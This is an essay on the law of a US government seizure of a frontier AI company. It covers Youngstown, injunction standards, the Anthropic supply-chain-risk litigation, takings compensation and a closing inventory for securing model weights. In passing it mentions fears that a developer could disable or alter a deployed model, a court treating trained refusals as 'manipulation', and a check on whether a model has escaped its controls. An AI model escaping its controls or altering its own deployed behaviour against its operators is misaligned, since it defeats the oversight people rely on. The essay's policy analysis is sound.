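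The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home that night. On 9 April another judge, Alexander Holtzoff, refused them a temporary order, partly because they could sue for damages later. The case then passed to Judge David Pine. A government lawyer argued before him that only elections and impeachment limit a president's power in an emergency. Pine ruled the seizure illegal on 29 April and issued an injunction the next day. Within hours the Court of Appeals suspended the injunction by five votes to four, so the government kept the mills. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard it on 12 and 13 May, and ruled for the companies by six votes to three on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. Truman gave the mills back at once, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

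Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president needs authority from an Act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that Truman had neither. Commanding the armed forces did not entitle him to take factories to prevent a strike. Two laws, section 18 of the Selective Service Act and the Defense Production Act, did allow some seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It had described the Defense Production Act's procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Officials worried about an AI company whose systems improve every week would be tempted to make the same argument in court.

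### With Congress, without it or against it

Judges today rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had said about them. A president who acts with Congress's authorization has the most power, because he can use his own powers and whatever Congress can give him. Where Congress has said nothing, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome may depend on events as much as on legal theory. A president who defies Congress has only his own constitutional powers, minus whatever Congress may validly take away.

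The seizure of an AI company would be on the strongest legal ground under a conservatorship law, which Congress has not yet passed, or under section 18, if the company had actually refused a proper military order. The Supreme Court's January 2025 ruling on TikTok gives some idea of how such a case might go. Congress had passed a law that forced the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market. The justices unanimously upheld the law a week after hearing the case, even though they assumed that it burdened free speech.

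Without a statute authorizing the seizure, the government would argue that Congress has never considered an intelligence explosion and so has not forbidden the president to deal with one. *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) would help a little. In that case, the Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, although no law clearly said he could, because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. But Congress has no comparable history of accepting seizures of technology companies.

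The company would reply that Congress has already legislated on the matter. It repealed the Defense Production Act's long-lapsed requisition power, attached conditions to section 18, and excluded American companies' property from the emergency power to confiscate. Truman lost on a similar record, since Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power in 1947. The government could plausibly argue that the repeal only removed a provision no longer in force, but it would still have to explain why it ignored section 18. Justice Tom Clark, one of the six who ruled against Truman, thought that a president may act alone in a grave emergency, but he voted for the companies because Congress had laid down procedures and Truman had not followed them. A judge who believed everything officials said about the danger could still vote against a seizure for that reason.

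### Stopping a seizure in the first days

A temporary restraining order keeps things as they are until a judge can hold a proper hearing. An order issued without hearing from the government lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can ordinarily extend it once for the same period. To get an order, the company must show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer harm no later judgment could repair, that this harm outweighs the harm an order would do to the government, and that the order would serve the public interest. The Supreme Court set out this test for preliminary injunctions in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), and judges apply much the same one to temporary orders. The plaintiffs in *Winter*, who wanted to protect whales from naval sonar, lost mainly because the Court gave more weight to the Navy's need to train.

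A company whose property the government has taken has particular trouble proving irreparable harm. The Constitution allows the government to take property for public use if it pays, and the owner can sue for the money in the Court of Federal Claims. Money is therefore normally an adequate remedy, so judges normally will not stop the taking. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned data that a pesticide maker had given to regulators, and repeated it in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). Model weights are also secret commercial information, so a company could not avoid the rule merely because they are not land or machinery.

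The steel companies got their injunction because the rule against enjoining a taking when the owner can sue for compensation covers only takings that the law authorizes. Earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything from the government when an official took property without authority. Justice Black added that if the government ran a going business, the damage would be hard or impossible to measure. The doubt about payment is weaker now, because the Federal Circuit held in *Del-Rio Drilling* (1998) that owners can sometimes recover even when the official acted unlawfully. Black's point about measurement is stronger, because nobody can say with confidence how much an AI company would lose if outsiders read its research records or a third of its researchers resigned.

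An administration that wanted to keep what it had taken would therefore cite a statute in the order and promise to pay. The case for an injunction would then depend mostly on whether the statute covered the seizure.

### Old statutes and new speech

The company would argue that Congress did not authorize the takeover. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear words from Congress before it accepts that an old or general law gives the executive a power of vast economic and political importance. Using a law about "articles or materials" to take over a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is close to a textbook example of a case the doctrine covers.

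The tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, strengthens the argument. On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not let the president impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and they declined to make an exception for emergency laws. The other three relied on ordinary statutory interpretation. The government would cite Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented in the case and argues that Congress deliberately writes national security laws broadly and that the doctrine should not apply to them. The ruling would weaken the legal case for a seizure based on a strained reading of a statute, but it would matter much less if Congress had written "AI model weights" into the law.

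Free speech is a less certain defence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and in 2024 the Supreme Court treated a social network's choice of which posts to show as expression. But in that case Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the same is true when the owners leave the choice to an AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit.

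The company's free speech claim would depend largely on what officials ordered. If they told it to train a model to help with surveillance that the model now refuses to assist, the company could argue that the state was forcing it to express a view it rejects. An order to halt a training run because of its size or speed has nothing to do with anyone's opinions, and courts judge such rules more leniently. The Supreme Court did so in 1968, when it upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card in protest. The company would probably lose on speech if the government only stopped its research, but it would have a serious argument if the new managers began to change the model's answers.

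### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over Anthropic's contract has come closest to testing these arguments. On 27 February 2026, a little over an hour after President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive government systems. He relied on Section 3252 of the military code, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers manipulation by "any person". Challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the appeals court in Washington, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one suit there and another in California.

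In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, 17 days after the filing. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. Lin heard the main arguments in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* on 30 July, according to Parloff (2026), and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on almost everything.

Lin's reasons appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, dated three days after the public announcements. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. Anthropic stated under oath that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. By the summer, the government's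 lawyers relied mainly on a loss of trust.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken them anyway. Officials' own statements made that hard to prove. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". Days earlier, he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed the company about a possible contract, writing "we are very close here".

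Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because it gave the company no notice and no chance to answer. Judges weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the burden of a fuller procedure, and they allow officials to act first when a matter is urgent. Lin saw no urgency, and thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of its technology. Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim against Trump's order, the closest of its claims to *Youngstown*, failed. That result is weak evidence of how a court would treat a seizure, since everyone agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

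In the Washington case, by contrast, three D.C. Circuit judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act, four weeks after Anthropic asked them to (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). They accepted that the company would probably suffer irreparable harm, because it had no way to recover lost business from the government. But they weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during a war. They did not decide who was right, and they expedited the case.

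Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". On 25 September, both judges upheld the designation, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that Anthropic had done so by training its model to refuse certain tasks. The majority decided that a hearing after the designation was enough because the government needed to act quickly. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public advocacy.

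Henderson thought Congress had meant the 2018 Act to be used against saboteurs. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda, defends the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin's California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

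On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The September decision is the latest ruling, so the designation under the 2018 Act stands while the one under section 3252 does not.

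The table counts the days from the government's action to the first court decision on blocking it, and to the main ruling.

| Case | Government's action | First decision | Main ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills | 8 April 1952 | 1 day (refused) | 55 days, Supreme Court |
| Worldwide tariffs | 2 April 2025 | 20 days (refused) | 324 days, Supreme Court |
| Anthropic, California | 27 February 2026 | 27 days (granted) | 181 days, trial court |
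| Anthropic, Washington | 3 March 2026 | 36 days (refused) | 206 days, appeals court |

Judges can move faster than this. In 1971, 15 days after the government first sued, the Supreme Court decided whether newspapers could print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The seizure of a leading AI company would probably get similar attention. Still, in the steel, tariff and Washington cases the government's measures stayed in force until the main ruling, so an administration could reasonably expect to hold a seized company for several weeks even if it eventually lost.

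### Secrecy and necessity as defences

The Anthropic rulings show how much national security deference depends on which judges hear the case. Both courts said they owe the government deference, but Lin compared the Pentagon's fears with its conduct and did not find them credible. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the Washington majority accepted the secretary's judgement even though the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter a deployed model. The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. In Lin's earlier account, Anthropic cannot update a model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before using it.

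Judges may defer less to the government when it seizes a company. The hypothetical company would lose control of its own business, whereas Anthropic lost a customer, so no judge could call the harm contained and financial. The government would also fear a greater harm, however. It could best prepare by compiling a dated technical record before it issued the order and before any official publicly attacked the company. The record would include evaluators' measurements and explain why a short halt would not be enough.

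Some of that evidence would be secret. A judge can read classified material without showing it to the company, but in *Ralls* (2014) the appeals court in Washington held that a Chinese-owned firm, which the president had ordered to sell wind farms near a naval site, had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. The government would struggle to justify withholding evidence about the speed multiplier on grounds of secrecy, since that evidence comes from the company's own computers. It could more easily justify withholding intelligence on Chinese theft of the weights, in which case the company might never learn why it had lost.

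The government could also plead necessity, arguing that it had no time to ask Congress. The Court has applied this defense strictly since *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), when it held an army officer personally liable for taking a trader's goods during the Mexican War. The Court said that the danger must be immediate and the need too urgent to wait for another remedy. A three-day halt while officials check whether a model has escaped its controls might meet this standard. Each additional week would make it harder to explain why the president had not gone to Congress.

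### What a late ruling can undo

After 55 days of government control, the steel companies got back the same mills, with the same furnaces and managers. If the hypothetical AI company won on the same timetable, a judge could order officials to leave and restore the managers' passwords, and could forbid the government to use what it had taken. Judges and regulators can also order deletion. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum destroy face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent.

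Compliance with such an order would be much harder to verify if the weights had been on classified government networks. Officials could swear that they had deleted every copy, and the company's experts might not have the clearance to check. Judges who would not make the Pentagon keep an unwanted supplier in wartime might be just as reluctant to cut off a model that an intelligence agency had begun to rely on. A court order also could not erase what government engineers had learned about how the company trains its models.

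If officials let the successor model's training run continue, the company would make as much progress in those eight weeks as it would in about eleven months at its ordinary pace, with the state choosing the experiments and perhaps adding its own chips and data. Giving the company the new model would leave it with a system its managers had never tested. Destroying the model would waste the work and might leave a foreign rival ahead. If an injunction wrongly kept the government out, a dangerous training run would continue, and a later ruling for the government could not reverse that damage either.

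The terms a judge sets in the first few days may therefore matter more than the final judgment. When the Supreme Court left the mills in Sawyer's hands in May 1952, it barred him from changing wages or working conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. A judge could similarly leave officials in possession of an AI company but stop the training run, forbid new copies of the weights and require a log of everyone who opens them. The company would lose part of its lead over its rivals while it waited, and if it won, the remaining dispute would be over money.

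## What the owners would be paid

Owners who could not get their company back could still demand money for it. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment entitles them to "just compensation" but gives no method for setting it. The Supreme Court developed one in cases about tugboats, coal mines and a laundry, and judges would have to apply it to a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

### Claiming the money

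When the government files a condemnation suit, a federal district court sets the price in the same case. If officials instead seize the company by order, the owners must bring their own claim in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act of 1887, and a judge decides it without a jury. The Takings Clause alone can support such a claim, according to precedents listed in Midpage's *Starr International Company v. United States* (2017). Owners have six years to file, and appeals go to the Federal Circuit.

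The Treasury would normally pay a final judgment from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation with no upper limit. A president could therefore commit the country to a trillion-dollar debt without a vote in Congress by signing a seizure order. That gives judges another reason to read an ambiguous statute narrowly. In *Bell Atlantic v. FCC* (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington held that regulators could not make telephone companies house their rivals' equipment, partly because Congress had not clearly agreed to pay for the space.

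The Constitution allows the government to take property before paying for it, provided the owners have a reliable way to obtain payment, with interest for the delay. The Army occupied an Omaha laundry in November 1942, and the owners were still disputing the price in June 1949, when the Supreme Court sent the case back for more evidence in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States*. Congress can shorten the wait by providing for an advance. A law from the First World War let the president set a price for coal, pay part of it at once and leave the owner to sue for the rest. The Navy requisitioned more than 60,000 tons from one company on those terms between 1919 and 1921, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. New River Collieries* (1923) that the company was entitled to the market price instead of the president's.

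### The market price without the government's own demand

The government usually owes owners fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the date of the taking. *United States v. Miller* (1943) concerned land in California that the government needed to reroute a railway that a new dam would flood. Prices in the area had risen once people knew about the project. The Court held that owners could not claim this increase if their land had probably been within the project from the time the government committed itself to it.

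*United States v. Cors* (1949) concerned a steam tug that the government requisitioned during World War II, when its own need for ships had raised the price of tugs. The Supreme Court held that the owner was entitled to the market price minus any increase caused by the government's demand.

If shares in an AI company jumped because traders expected a federal buyout, the government would not have to pay for the jump. It would have to pay for a rise that came from the model's abilities, because private customers would pay for those abilities too. The government also may not drive down the share price by announcing a takeover and then pay the lower amount. Economists for both sides would have to estimate what the shares would have cost if nobody had expected the government to act.

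### Customers, know-how and weights

*Kimball Laundry* is the most useful precedent for a company whose value lies mostly outside its buildings. The Army ran the laundry for soldiers until March 1946. It kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the three brothers who owned the laundry stayed on as manager. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year and $45,776 for unusual wear to the machines. It awarded nothing for the value of the laundry's customer base, which the business had been unable to serve for more than three years.

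The Court held, by five votes to four, that the government also had to pay for the laundry's customers. When the government takes only premises, it owes nothing for the business itself, because the owner can usually move the business elsewhere. The laundry had nowhere to go and didn't know when it would get its plant back, so the Army had in effect taken its customers as well. Both in this situation and when the state takes over a business to keep running it, the government must pay for the "going-concern value", which is what the organization adds to the worth of its physical property.

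The Court limited owners' claims to value that they could have transferred to a buyer. Good management gives a business some momentum, but it fades unless the next managers keep up the effort. An AI company's experiment records, code and training recipes would pass to a buyer. Its researchers' unwritten knowledge would pass only if the researchers stayed, and the company doesn't own them. The government would therefore owe little for that knowledge, although it may be what the government most needs.

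Companies hardly ever sell the weights of an unreleased model, so the weights have no market price. For property of this kind, the Court said, a judge can only make "a guess, as well informed as possible" about what a voluntary sale would have brought. The opinion repeats Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's rule that "the question is what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained". An agency would therefore not owe more because it used the weights to win a war.

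Owners of intangible property also face a heavier burden of proof. Land always has some value, so proof of ownership guarantees some payment. The owner of something intangible must show with solid evidence that a buyer would have paid for it, or receive nothing. Past profits are one kind of evidence. The Court also accepted that a business losing money may have going-concern value, and that its gross income can help measure that value. A company like OpenAI would rely on this reasoning.

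Weights and training methods are also trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property if state law treats them that way. It found a possible taking only for pesticide data that Monsanto gave the government between 1972 and 1978, when a federal statute promised confidentiality, because the company had no good reason to expect secrecy outside those years. An AI company that gives officials its weights for testing should therefore get a written promise of confidentiality first.

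The main right in a secret is the right to keep others out, so copying it can be a taking even if the company keeps the original. The owner may lose little if officials use the copy only for safety tests on a sealed network, but could quickly lose most of the secret's value if they pass it to a rival contractor. Courts are still working out how far this protection goes in AI. According to Lawfare, xAI has argued that California took its property by requiring developers to publish a general description of their training data.

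### Profits and losses during a short seizure

The government seized most of the country's coal mines in 1943 to avert a strike. It made managers act as its agents and post signs reading "United States Property!" Pewee Coal got its mine back after five and a half months and sued for $36,128.96, its whole operating loss for the period. The claims court awarded $2,241.26, mostly for a wage increase the government had imposed.

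In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the seizure was a taking, even though the managers had stayed, but they divided over who should bear the losses. Four held that a government that runs a business receives its profits and bears its losses like any other proprietor. Justice Stanley Reed supplied the fifth vote for the award but thought the government should pay only for losses it had caused. The other four would have paid nothing. Reed's narrower view is the safer guide because it was enough to decide the case.

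Suppose the government holds the hypothetical company for ninety days. On Reed's view, it would owe the owners for customers who left because of the seizure and for computing power it diverted to its own tests, but not for losses the company would have made anyway. It is less clear who should get the profits from a new model finished while the state is in charge. This might happen because, at a multiplier of 6, ninety days would produce about eighteen months' worth of ordinary research. If the state is the proprietor, it could claim the new model as its own. The owners would answer that the model was developed from their weights, code and data. None of the wartime cases settles this, because the seized businesses, such as coal mines, did not produce improved versions of their own main assets.

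### What AIG's shareholders got

The government can also demand ownership as a condition of help. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent AIG, an insurer close to bankruptcy, $85 billion at 12 percent interest in return for 79.9 percent of its equity. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued in November 2011. It wanted more than $20 billion for itself and other shareholders, according to the Federal Circuit's *Starr International Company v. US* (2017).

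In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve Act had not authorized the bank to demand equity. That made the deal an "illegal exaction", in which the government obtains money or property without legal authority. But the judge awarded no damages. *Starr International Co. v. United States*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, explains that he concluded the shareholders had lost nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. Quimbee's *Starr International Co. v. United States* reports that the government made a profit of $22.7 billion on the rescue. Because the judge based damages on the shareholders' loss, Starr received none of that profit.

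In 2017, the Federal Circuit threw out even the finding of illegality. It held that any claim about the equity belonged to AIG, not its shareholders, so it did not decide whether the government had broken the law. It also upheld the rejection of a separate claim about a later reorganization of the shares (Justia's *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017)). AIG itself had chosen not to sue (Insurance Journal's *Court Denies Shareholder Claim Against AIG Bailout Case Led by Starr’s Greenberg* (2017)). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, almost ten years after the rescue.

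The reason for awarding nothing would not apply to a thriving AI company, but the ruling on who may sue still would. If the government bought existing shares by force, each shareholder could claim the price of their shares. If it made the company issue new shares to the Treasury, or put a conservator over the board, the claim might belong to the company, and the government's own appointees could be deciding whether to sue. Law & Liberty's *From Kelo to Starr* objects that the government can then unlawfully deprive shareholders of ownership and control as long as it leaves them their shares. A conservatorship law for AI companies could close this serious gap by letting an independent representative of the shareholders sue.

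### An example with current prices

Anthropic is the easiest frontier company to value, because its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts the company at about $1.5 trillion at that price, counting staff options and restricted shares. Trading opened at $111.50, or about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares closed at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, which implies about $1.75 trillion. A court valuing the company that day could have defended any figure between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion.

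OpenAI is not publicly traded, but investors reportedly valued it at $1.25 trillion in early November, up from $852 billion in March (Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026)). The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no confirmation from the company. A funding round is weaker evidence of a company's value than a stock market price, because a few investors negotiate it and often receive special rights. Google DeepMind and xAI have no price of their own because each belongs to a larger group.

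The table compares several possible compensation amounts with federal spending in fiscal year 2025, which was about $7.0 trillion. The deficit that year was about $1.8 trillion.

| Case | Basis | Amount | Share of a year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy Anthropic | Offer price, $83 | $1.5 trillion | 21% |
| Buy Anthropic | First-day close, $97 | $1.75 trillion | 25% |
| Buy Anthropic | First-day close plus 30% for control | $2.3 trillion | 33% |
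| Buy Anthropic | After news that doubles the price | $3.5 trillion | 50% |
| Buy OpenAI | November funding round | $1.25 trillion | 18% |
| Hold Anthropic for ninety days | A quarter's adjusted operating profit | $1.8 billion | 0.03% |
| Hold Anthropic for ninety days | 10% a year on $1.75 trillion | $43 billion | 0.6% |
| Hold OpenAI for ninety days | A quarter's adjusted operating loss | $10.9 billion | 0.2% |

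Buying Anthropic at the first day's closing price would cost nearly as much as the government borrowed in fiscal 2025. Private buyers usually pay extra for control of a listed company, but the 30 percent premium in the table only illustrates what owners might ask. If the government paid late, interest at 4 percent would add $70 billion a year. The blogger betterthanrandom warns in *Wind of change* that borrowing over $1 trillion to buy half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would push up bond yields. At the November prices, half of OpenAI and Anthropic would cost $1.5 trillion, even without xAI.

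The government would recover some of the money by acquiring Anthropic's cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts $131 billion before the listing, and the new shares and a private placement brought in about $105 billion more. The government would also take on $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About half falls due by the end of 2030, which is more than $100 billion a year. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* gives lower totals of $518 billion and $807 billion, which are based on other disclosures and count the contracts differently.

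These commitments would not be an extra payment to shareholders, because the share price already takes them into account. They would still commit federal money for years, unless the government took only the assets and left the contracts behind, in which case it would have no computers to run the models on. Anthropic's lenders would have a claim on the compensation before its shareholders did. One lender, Broadcom, holds $42 billion of chip notes with 9 percent interest that compounds instead of being paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

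A ninety-day possession would be far cheaper, but the two estimates for Anthropic differ by a factor of more than 20. The lower one uses its third quarter, when it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, according to Mowshowitz. The higher one assumes that an owner would want a normal return on the company's value in exchange for lending it out. In *Kimball Laundry*, the Court suggested estimating what the business would have earned during the occupation, which favours the lower figure. For OpenAI, Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. The government would bear such a loss under the proprietor theory in *Pewee Coal*, but under Reed's theory it would bear only any increase in the loss that it had caused.

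Neither method covers a fall in the company's value while the government holds it, which is probably the loss owners would fear most. If Anthropic's shares were worth 30 percent less when the government returned the company, because researchers had left and rivals had caught up, the owners would lose about $525 billion. In *Kimball Laundry*, the Court refused to measure compensation for a temporary taking by the fall in market value between seizure and return. It reasoned that an owner whose property kept its price would then get no rent. For an AI company, the same rule could mean that the owners receive rent but bear most of the loss in value themselves. Their best response would be a separate claim for any leaked trade secrets, since that loss is permanent.

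### Before or after the news

The price depends on the company's value on the date of the taking, and AI companies' values change quickly. Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May (Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*), and its value rose by about 80 percent in six months, though part of the increase was new cash. Choosing a date one month earlier or later could change the price by more than $100 billion.

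If the hypothetical company were listed, its share price would not reflect the secret model, so a government that seized the company on that Monday and paid the morning's price would get the breakthrough for nothing. The owners could rightly reply that fair market value assumes a buyer who knows the relevant facts, and that such a buyer would have asked to see the laboratory's records. But that buyer would also have seen the safety tests and guessed that officials might intervene, a risk that would lower the price.

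If the news came out first, the share price might double, or it might collapse because investors would expect a stop order. A court would try to exclude any change caused by the expected takeover. Prices already reflect some of this risk. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that orders like the export restrictions of June 2026 could recur. Schneier and Sanders propose buying after a crash, when the price would be lowest, but an intelligence explosion is unlikely to begin at a company that investors think has little value.

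### Whether owners are owed an intelligence explosion

A company that could lawfully finish an intelligence explosion might be worth many times its present price. The government would argue that nobody has a right to run such research unsupervised, so the public owes the owners nothing for stopping it. One precedent it could cite dates from 1942, when the War Production Board closed non-essential gold mines to free workers and equipment. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the closure was regulation and not a taking, because the government had not occupied or used the mines.

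In two other cases, the Court limited what the government had to pay. In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), it awarded a pepper dealer the legal ceiling price, although the dealer had hoped to hold the pepper until price controls ended. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), a ranch was worth more because its owners had permits to graze cattle on neighbouring federal land. The government did not have to pay for that extra value, since it could have cancelled the permits. Investors in AI companies also knew the danger. Anthropic told them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

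Another reason to pay less, from Senator Sanders, is that the companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, replies that taking the shares without payment would violate the Takings Clause. Sanders's argument better supports paying the writers and artists whose work the companies used than giving the Treasury a discount.

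The owners' strongest point is that no American law forbade the research when the government took the company. Judges value property under the law on the day it is taken, with some allowance for likely changes. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is still a bill, and an official's opinion that research is too dangerous does not make it illegal. The gold mine case also helps the government only if the government stops the research, because if it continues the training run under its own managers, it is using what it refuses to pay for.

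A court could value the company as a buyer would, by weighing the chances. Suppose the company is worth $1.75 trillion as an ordinary business and $10 trillion if the law lets it continue. If a buyer put the chance of permission at 10 percent, the price would be 0.9 × 1.75 + 0.1 × 10, or about $2.6 trillion. At 50 percent, it would be about $5.9 trillion. But no one could support the $10 trillion figure with past sales, so *Kimball Laundry*'s requirement of solid evidence would probably keep most of it out of the award.

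A government that stopped the research under a law covering every AI company would have a good case for paying only the value of the ordinary business. A government that seized one company and kept improving its models should expect to pay for at least part of what the owners could have earned from those improvements. A halt for safety checks followed by months of government research would fall between these cases, and the owners would cite each new experiment to argue that the earlier halt should not reduce their compensation.

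### Founders, staff, charities and foreign investors

Anthropic's seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and would be paid for it like other shareholders. They also jointly hold a single Class F share, which has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters but no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Compensation covers only what an owner could have sold, so the government might owe little or nothing for the share that matters most for control.

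Employees who own shares outright would have the same claim as other shareholders. Payment for unvested shares and options is less certain, because it depends on continued work and on the terms of each award. Employees bought out in cash would also lose the chance of further gains. A state-owned company would have no shares to give its staff, whereas OpenAI gave its staff $2.6 billion in stock in the third quarter.

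Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity. The market price already reflects investors' acceptance of lower profits for the sake of safety, so it would be unfair to pay them less than that price for the same reason, though the government could argue for doing so. A wholly owned subsidiary holds almost 847 million Anthropic shares for public-benefit purposes, worth about $82 billion at the first day's close. The government would own the subsidiary once it bought Anthropic, so it would not need to pay for those shares.

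Part of the payment for OpenAI would go to a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26 percent of the business in the October 2025 restructuring. Later funding rounds have diluted that stake, but even a fifth of $1.25 trillion would be $250 billion. That would make the foundation by far the richest in the country and let it finance AI research outside the government's control.

OpenAI's investors include SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi, according to Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026). Under many investment treaties, foreign investors can take a government to international arbitration if it seizes their property without prompt and adequate payment. The United States has no such treaty with Japan or the United Arab Emirates. A 1953 treaty with Japan promises just compensation, but only the two governments can take disputes under it to the International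 Court of Justice. American trade agreements with South Korea and Singapore do allow investors to seek arbitration, subject to exceptions for national security. Arbitrators often let shareholders claim for a fall in the value of their shares. A Korean or Singaporean fund might therefore recover money where American shareholders, after *Starr*, could not sue.

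## Taking control of the weights and the computers

The government would need working control of the hypothetical company within hours of announcing the takeover. Surrounding the head office with federal marshals would give it little control, because the weights sit on rented machines in several places and an engineer at home can read, copy or delete them from a laptop. The government would have to control who can log in, so the most important people on the first night would be the few administrators who can create accounts, change permissions and turn off logging.

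### The first hours and days

Officials would need an inventory before they acted, and only someone inside the company could give them a reliable one.

| What to secure | Where copies may be | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Storage systems, machines that run the model, backups, researchers' test machines | Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model |
| Training checkpoints (saved states of an unfinished run) | Storage beside the training cluster | A thief could continue the training, and the company can't resume without them |
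| Code | Code repositories, laptops | It contains the methods for training and testing |
| Data and experiment records | Databases, internal documents, messages | They show what the company has tried and what failed |
| Access credentials | Password vaults, scripts, the settings of AI agents | They open everything else |
| Logs | The company's systems and its cloud providers' | They show who has copied what |

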